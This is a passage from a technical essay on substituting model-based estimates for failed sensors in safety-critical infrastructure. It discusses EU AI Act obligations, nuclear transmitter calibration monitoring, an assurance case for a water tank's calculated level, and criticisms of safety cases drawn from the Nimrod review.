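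Its recitals, the explanatory text at the front, describe such components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. By that description, a level estimate that drives a waterworks' high-level alarm would probably qualify, while one that keeps an ordinary control loop running might not. The broader general definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a cautious supplier would assume that both uses qualify.

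Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. Two of these requirements are especially relevant to predictions that replace sensor readings. The people who oversee the system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Systems that keep learning after sale must guard against feedback loops, in which a model's outputs bias its later inputs. A data historian that stores estimates as if they were readings creates that kind of loop. Suppliers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, so the law does not guarantee that an outsider examines the evidence.

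As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers also debated how far the Act should apply to machinery. Owners should check the text in force before planning around these dates.

### Nuclear calibration monitoring

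The most useful precedent comes from nuclear power, where US regulators have accepted a model of a sensor for one narrow purpose. Technicians have traditionally calibrated a reactor's safety-related transmitters at each refuelling, every 18 to 24 months. Most transmitters are still within tolerance, and the work exposes technicians to radiation and occasionally introduces faults.

In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted in principle a method that lets plants calibrate transmitters less often. Software compares each transmitter's reading with an estimate of the true value, based on duplicate transmitters or a model of related signals. When the difference exceeds a set limit, the plant schedules that transmitter for calibration. In 2021 the NRC approved a similar method from the company Analysis and Measurement Services for extending the calibration intervals of pressure transmitters.

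Using a model only to help schedule a transmitter's maintenance is much safer than using it to replace the transmitter, because the transmitter still feeds the reactor's protection system. If the model is wrong, the plant does an unnecessary calibration or leaves a drifting transmitter in service for longer, alongside duplicate transmitters. The plant also keeps the cross-check that it would lose if an estimate replaced the transmitter.

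If four duplicate transmitters drift by the same amount, their average drifts with them, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Under the method accepted in 2000, the plant therefore still calibrates at least one transmitter in each group at every refuelling, which gives it a reference independent of the software.

Many reactor protection systems have four channels and trip the reactor when any two signal a shutdown. If one transmitter failed and a model estimated its value from the other three, the fourth channel would add no independent measurement. If two of the three then erred in the same direction, the estimate would probably err that way too, and three channels would appear to agree on the basis of two measurements. Under TR 5469, using a model to monitor calibration is level A2, and using it to replace the channel would be level A1.

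### An assurance case for the tank

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. TR 5469 mentions it as one way to present the overall argument for accepting an AI system. The tank's case could start from this claim:

*When the level transmitter fails, the controller may use the calculated level for up to 2.5 hours at a time and 88 hours a year, and the tank will still overflow no more than once in 2,000 years.*

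The 2.5 hours come from the earlier calculation, with a tolerance of 0.3 metres, a starting error of 0.05 metres and a flow error of at most 1 cubic metre an hour. The claim holds only while both flow meters are in calibration and the tank is in normal operation, which excludes startups. The claim depends on the sub-claims in the table.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
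| The flow error stays below 1 cubic metre an hour | Meter certificates, and a year of records comparing the flow balance with the working level transmitter | A leaking valve on a feed line without a meter |
| The time limit runs from the last reliable reading | Tests with a deliberately frozen transmitter | A transmitter that sticks while the level is steady |
| At 2.5 hours the controller closes the inlet | Regular tests of the timer and the valve | Operators who extend the limit to keep production going |
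| The safety function fails at most 0.46% of the time and shares no parts with control | Yearly tests, and a trace of its sensor, power supply, logic and valve | A part that both systems use |
| The tank runs on the estimate for no more than 88 hours a year | The historian's log of substituted values | Repairs that take longer than planned |

The table shows a design fault. The time limit and the safety function both close the inlet, so if they use the same valve, one stuck valve stops both from working. The plant needs a second valve, or a fallback that does not depend on the first.

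The weakest part of the argument is the assumed limit on the flow error, because meter certificates do not cover leaks. A steady leak would have shown up in the year of records as a mismatch with the working level transmitter, but a valve that starts leaking during the outage would not. The tank would overflow within 2.5 hours from its target level only if the total flow error reached 3.8 cubic metres an hour, nearly four times the assumed limit. A valve left partly open could cause this, since that error is less than 8% of the normal inflow.

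The assumed factor of ten for the extra risk is also uncertain and depends largely on how often such leaks happen. If the true factor were 100, the average rate of threatened overflows would rise from 0.109 to 0.199 a year. Even with the improved safety function, the tank would then overflow about once in 1,100 years. A manual reading one hour into each outage would be a cheap remedy. By then, a flow error of 3.8 cubic metres an hour would have moved the level by 0.38 metres, which a worker could easily detect with a dipstick.

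If a neural network supplied the level, the first sub-claim would need different evidence, but the others would stay the same. The engineers could not take an error limit from a certificate. Even if the error stayed within tolerance in 299 independent replays, they could claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of exceeding it in a similar outage is below 1%. Most of the safety comes from the separate switch and the short time limit, so the assurance case could still hold with a mediocre estimator.

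### The objection that it becomes paperwork

Critics of assurance cases worry that people write them to justify a decision already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and the work had turned into a box-ticking exercise.

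Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the safety case format itself encourages this, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. She also notes that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. The bias toward supporting evidence is a particular concern with learned models, because a supplier can fill a case with impressive accuracy figures from historical data that doesn't cover the conditions in which the sensor fails.

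Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change how people use it, with shorter cases that the people who run the equipment write themselves and can understand. Other researchers have proposed including doubts in the argument by listing what could defeat each claim and requiring someone to answer it. The last column of the tank's table does this in a small way, and the shared valve was noticed only because the two sub-claims were next to each other.

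This reply is convincing only if the assurance case can change what the plant does. BP's operating-envelope programme at Texas City could not do that, because it had no upper limit for the tower's level. A plant manager could test the tank's case by asking what happens when the log reaches 88 hours in September. The case is working if the tank then stops running on the estimate until the new year. Before anyone raises the limit to 120 hours, the engineers should have to redo the calculation, and someone outside the production team should have to approve the change.
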